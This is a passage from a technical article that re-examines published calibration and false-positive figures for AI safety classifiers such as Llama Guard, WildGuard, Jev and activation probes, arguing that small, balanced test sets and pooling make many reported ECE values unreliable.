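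A team can also ask for confidence that the true rate is below the target, instead of close to it. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives the smallest number of harmless examples that can support such a claim:

m = ln(δ)/ln(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the target and δ the accepted chance of being wrong. For a 1% target and 95% confidence this is 299, in line with the rule of three. The threshold then has to be the highest of the 299 scores, so a single odd example can push it up and cause the classifier to miss many harmful messages. More examples allow a less extreme choice. With 10,000, the fifth-highest score gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

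Tied scores cause another problem, because a threshold can't separate messages with the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, holding GPT-4o to a 1% target reduced the share of harmful actions it caught from 89% to 56%. Breaking ties at random raised that share to 80%, but 17% of all decisions then depended on the random draw.

For the moderation classifier above, a threshold of 0.7 has a false positive rate of 0.03%. At that rate, the team needs about 82,000 harmless messages to expect 25 false positives. A message below the threshold can't be a false positive, so the team can draw about 82,000 random messages and label only the 170 or so that score above 0.7. Skipping those labels and treating all the traffic as harmless would greatly overstate the false positive rate, because 85% of the messages above the threshold are harmful.

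The threshold is also reliable only for messages like those the team used to set it. Rajendhran and colleagues set theirs for a 1% false positive rate on web documents. Across 19 other collections of human writing, the rate averaged 0.6% but was 4.8% in one.

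## How many labels published safety-classifier evaluations used

Most published evaluations of safety classifiers report calibration error as a single number. Few also give the size of the test set, the bins and roughly how the scores are distributed, all of which a reader needs to work out how much of that number could be due to chance.

### Twelve test sets from 2024

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues posted a comparison of nine guard models. It is easier to check than most because it gives the number of safe and unsafe examples in eleven of its twelve test sets. The models are now old, but newer evaluations still use many of the same test sets.

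The ECEs group predictions by confidence into 15 equal-width bins from 0 to 1. Confidence never falls below 0.5, so only the top eight bins can contain predictions. The null ECE column below gives the average ECE for a perfectly calibrated guard whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. That spread is close to the worst case for noise, and a guard with most of its confidence above 0.9 would have much less.

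| Test set | Items | Harmful | Null ECE | Lowest and highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 1,680 | 31% | 0.022 | 0.090 to 0.338 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 2,853 | 13% | 0.017 | 0.082 to 0.205 |
| Aegis, prompts | 359 | 65% | 0.047 | 0.120 to 0.347 |
| XSTest, prompts | 450 | 44% | 0.042 | 0.050 to 0.235 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 1,725 | 44% | 0.021 | 0.080 to 0.286 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100 | 100% | not meaningful | 0.044 to 0.326 |
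| HarmBench, prompts | 239 | 100% | not meaningful | 0.063 to 0.681 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 2,000 | 55% | 0.020 | 0.109 to 0.323 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 2,000 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.094 to 0.309 |
| HarmBench, responses | 596 | 45% | 0.037 | 0.128 to 0.272 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 1,725 | 17% | 0.021 | 0.077 to 0.525 |

The main finding, that these guards were badly calibrated, still clearly holds. On every test set with more than 1,000 items, even the best guard's ECE was more than three times the null value, and most guards' ECEs were far higher.

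Like the split by true label described earlier, the two prompt sets with no safe examples would show gaps even for a perfectly calibrated guard. A guard would get an ECE of zero on them only if it gave every prompt a score of 1, so their ECE mostly reflects how readily it labels prompts unsafe.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair miscalibration with contextual calibration, which rescales a guard's output according to what the guard predicts for an empty input. For the guard WildGuard, this cut the ECE on the two all-harmful sets from 0.044 and 0.063 to 0.002 and 0.001, but raised it on the OpenAI Moderation set from 0.338 to 0.587.

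The published averages give these two sets the same weight as the others. Leaving them out changes which guard comes first:

| Guard | Average ECE, all seven prompt sets | Average ECE, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 |
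| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 |

On the mixed sets, all six guards are within about 0.05 of each other, and WildGuard loses its lead.

The results for temperature scaling also need some care, because Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and then included XSTest in the average. For the original Llama Guard, the average ECE on prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.263, and XSTest alone accounts for nearly three quarters of that improvement. On OpenAI Moderation, the same temperature raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.120.

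### Ten response models, 33 to 69 responses each

The twelfth test set has 602 jailbreak attempts and the responses to them. Liu and colleagues split it by the model that wrote each response and kept ten groups of 33 to 69 responses, 540 in total. They conclude that the reliability of guards varies with the model that wrote the response.

With 50 responses, the null ECE is about 0.02 if nearly all predictions have a confidence around 0.97, about 0.09 if 70% do and the rest are spread out, and about 0.12 if confidence is evenly spread. An ECE of 0.10 in one of these groups may therefore be little evidence of miscalibration.

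The differences between groups are noisy too. For an overconfident guard, ECE is close to mean confidence minus accuracy, so its standard error is about the same as that of accuracy. That is 0.059 for a group of average size (54 responses) at 75% accuracy. If a guard's true calibration error were the same in all ten groups, its highest and lowest measured ECEs would differ by about 0.18 on average, and by more than 0.26 about one time in twenty.

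| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.105 | 0.494 | 0.389 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.058 | 0.394 | 0.336 |
| WildGuard | 0.092 | 0.373 | 0.281 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.030 | 0.301 | 0.271 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 0.064 | 0.267 | 0.203 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.171 | 0.365 | 0.194 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.174 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.222 | 0.408 | 0.186 |
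| MD-Judge | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.118 |

By this rough test, the first two Llama Guards vary between response models by more than chance would explain. WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral barely pass the cutoff, which is weak evidence when nine guards are tested. The differences for the other five are about what chance would produce.

Liu and colleagues suggest that HarmBench-Llama, HarmBench-Mistral and WildGuard generalize better because their training data included responses from many models. These three have the lowest average ECEs across the ten groups, but their ECEs vary between groups at least as much as those of the Aegis guards, whose training responses all came from one model.

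Small groups also raise the average ECE. MD-Judge has an ECE of 0.129 on the full jailbreak set, but its average over the ten groups is 0.212. If its true gap were 0.13 everywhere, noise alone would raise the expected ECE in a group of 54 to about 0.16. The rest of the increase may come from errors that cancel when the groups are combined.

HarmBench-Llama's ECE is instead higher on the full set (0.271) than on average over the groups (0.201). Combining groups can't raise a binned error above their weighted average. The 62 responses outside the ten groups would need an ECE of about 0.92 to explain the difference, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

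The comparison between prompts and responses on the full jailbreak set is much more reliable. For the six guards that classify both, the ECE was 0.349 to 0.693 on prompts and 0.121 to 0.308 on responses. Each guard's two figures differ by at least 0.19, while the standard error with 602 items is only about 0.02. But the prompts are all jailbreak attempts, so their ECE probably has the same flaw as on the all-harmful sets and mostly reflects missed attacks.

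### LLaDA-Guard and the choice of test sets

Lek and colleagues report that LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE of thirteen guards, 0.0875 over seven test sets. They cut one set, SafeRLHF, to 1,000 prompt-response pairs. Another, PHTest, covers only one class, like an all-harmful set. All its prompts are harmless, so it can't measure calibration on harmful ones. The paper reports no bin count or confidence interval for these results.

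Llama Guard 3 comes second with an average ECE of 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard's lead of 0.0076 depends heavily on one test set, BeaverTails, where its ECE is 0.142 and Llama Guard 3's is 0.266. Without BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 would lead with an average of 0.067, against 0.079 for LLaDA-Guard. If you treat the seven sets as a sample of possible test sets, the standard error of the difference is about 0.027, more than three times the lead. More labels in each set wouldn't fix this, since most of the variation is between sets.

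LLaDA-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard 8B is more convincing. Qwen3Guard 8B has an average ECE of 0.138, and LLaDA-Guard's ECE is lower on six of the seven sets. The differences on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are 0.080 and 0.109, far more than noise could produce if these sets are about as large as the versions in the 2024 comparison.

A less comfortable result appears when you put the two evaluations side by side. Both tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on three of the same benchmarks:

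| Guard and test set | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 |

The second evaluation found lower errors in every case, often about half as large. Sampling noise can't be the main reason, because the benchmarks are nominally the same. The number of bins is also an unlikely explanation, since it matters little for a guard that is overconfident throughout. More likely causes are the prompt template, the method of extracting a probability from the guard's output, and the treatment of long texts. A team therefore can't assume that its own setup will reproduce a guard's published ECE, even on the same labels.

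### ResponseGuard and scores of zero or one

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard that reads a request, a response and sometimes an image, and returns a score without writing out any reasoning. Its ECE is 0.043 before temperature scaling and 0.015 after. Na doesn't report the number of labels, the base rate, the bins or an interval for these figures, or say which data were used to fit the temperature.

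Other results in the paper allow some of this to be inferred. The guard's mean confidence is 0.895 on text and 0.835 on images, and its error rates are 15.3% and 20.1%, or 17.2% overall. These rates imply that about 60% of the items are text. Mean confidence is then about 0.871 and accuracy 0.828, a difference of 0.043. This equals the reported ECE, so if the same items underlie all these figures, nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, which a single temperature can correct.

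Whether 0.015 is a good result depends on the missing sample size. With eight occupied bins and v = 0.12, a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average measured calibration error of 0.015 on about 2,700 labels. On 20,000 labels the average would be about 0.006, so 0.015 would suggest slight but real miscalibration.

Na also examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its scores were zero or one 99.8% of the time. The ECE of such a guard is almost the same as its error rate, because nearly all its scores express complete certainty. Very few labels are needed to detect this overconfidence. If the guard is wrong 15% of the time, a random sample of 20 labeled examples has a 96% chance of including at least one of its mistakes, and one mistake is enough to show that a score of exactly 1 or 0 can't be taken literally.

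Recalibration could replace the scores of 1 with a more accurate value, such as 0.85, but all the items that scored 1 would still share the same score. A team that wants fewer false alarms therefore has almost no room to raise its threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Jev, benchmark by benchmark

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) handle small test sets much more carefully in *Just Ask Jev*. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers questions about a text with probabilities. They asked it whether AI systems' outputs showed failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with a jailbreak. Their 44 benchmarks contain 7,193 items, an average of 163 each.

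The calibration analysis covers 31 benchmarks of 31 to 300 items each. The smallest, InstrumentalEval, has nine positive examples. The analysis uses ten equal-width bins to measure the calibration of the probability that the failure occurred, whereas the guard evaluations above measure the calibration of confidence in a verdict.

Guo and colleagues ran the null simulation described earlier for each benchmark, with 1,000 simulated sets of labels. The median ECE was 0.168 on the real labels, compared with 0.074 under perfect calibration. The real ECE was above the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs on 24 of the 31 benchmarks. If Jev were perfectly calibrated, we would expect that on one or two benchmarks.

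They attribute about half of the typical ECE to small samples, because the null value is nearly half the measured ECE. This probably overstates the role of noise, which adds much less to ECE when the true gaps are large. With this much noise, a true gap of about 0.165 in every bin would produce an ECE of 0.168. The debiased root-mean-square error had a median of 0.182.

#### How pooling hides the error

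When Guo and colleagues combined the benchmarks into one set, the ECE fell to 0.047. Larger samples reduce noise, but most of this drop comes from cancellation. Suppose Jev gives a score of 0.40 to every item in two benchmarks of 100 items:

| | Items | Score | Positive share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 too high |
| Benchmark B | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 too low |
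| Combined | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The real data follow this pattern. In a slightly larger pool that includes variants of the benchmarks, Jev's mean score was 0.344, close to the positive share of 0.362. Within individual files, the two differed by a median of 0.125. The gap was largest for social bias, where the mean score was 0.351 and the positive share was 0.897.

The pooled figure is accurate for this mix of benchmarks, but nobody's traffic has the same mix. A team that uses Jev to detect prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent) needs the error on prompt injections. The same applies to guards, because a low ECE across all harm categories could hide scores that are too high for violence and too low for fraud.

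Some of the error within a benchmark is unavoidable, because benchmark designers decide how common failures are and Jev can't determine that base rate from a single item. Guo and colleagues tried to infer each benchmark's base rate from the distribution of scores, without any labels, and correct for it. This made decisions at a threshold of 0.5 worse, so differences in base rate can't explain all of the error.

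Fitting the threshold on ten labels per benchmark raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793, but nearly all of this gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, the fitted threshold did slightly worse than 0.5. Ten labels are also far too few to show whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

The study's largest set of human labels comes from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. It covers 1,360 responses, each rated by five people, and the raters considered 290 of the responses harmful. Jev's ECE on this set was 0.062. An automated scorer that uses GPT-4o-mini had a better ECE, 0.045, but its calibration slope was only 0.34. At that slope, with an intercept of zero, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.83. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have favored the GPT-4o-mini scorer, even though its extreme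 scores were more exaggerated than Jev's.

### Activation probes on balanced data

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, so it takes very little compute to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The probes were tested on six datasets with 86 to 2,984 examples each.

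A calibration curve from the smallest set would be nearly worthless. With ten equal-mass bins and v = 0.15, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an average measured ECE of about 0.10 on 86 examples, compared with 0.018 on 2,984. The smallest set also has only 43 low-stakes examples, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, which is too coarse to measure the 1% rate the study uses as one of its operating points.

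McKenzie and colleagues built their test sets in a way that limits what even the largest can show about calibration. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example, dropped every example with a middling or uncertain rating, and balanced each set so that half the examples were high-stakes. Real traffic includes borderline cases, which probably receive many of a classifier's middling scores, and is unlikely to be exactly half high-stakes.

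The test set's balance also affects how the monitoring system chooses uncertain cases to send to a larger model. Because the probes weren't well calibrated, the system picks scores near the median rather than near 0.5. On a balanced test set, the median is close to the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless conversation, and the system would send the larger model the wrong cases. A few hundred labels from real traffic, chosen by score, would help the team find a better range of scores to send.

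### What companies disclose

There is even less public information about the calibration of classifiers in commercial use. OpenAI publishes ranking figures for its moderation model but no calibration figure.

Pinterest's language model labels more items for each policy area in a single day than any test set in this section contains. Pinterest could use these labels to check its risk scores, after weighting them and correcting for the language model's mistakes.

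The table below lists the evaluations whose calibration errors appear above. Only Guo and colleagues report how much error to expect from chance. In every test set with available class counts, at least 9% of the examples are harmful or positive, so none of these sets resembles traffic in which one message in a hundred or a thousand is harmful.

| Evaluation | Labels per test set | Events per test set | Bins | ECE | Interval for ECE |
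|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by benchmark | 100 to 2,853 | 100 to 1,106 | 15 | 0.044 to 0.681 | No |
| Liu and colleagues, by response model | 33 to 69 | Not given | 15 | 0.030 to 0.494 | No |
| Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard | 1,000 for SafeRLHF, others not given | Not given | Not given | 0.0875 on average | No |
| Na, ResponseGuard | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.043, then 0.015 | No |
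| Guo and colleagues, Jev | 31 to 300 | 9 to 211 | 10 | 0.168 (median) | No, but null ECE given |
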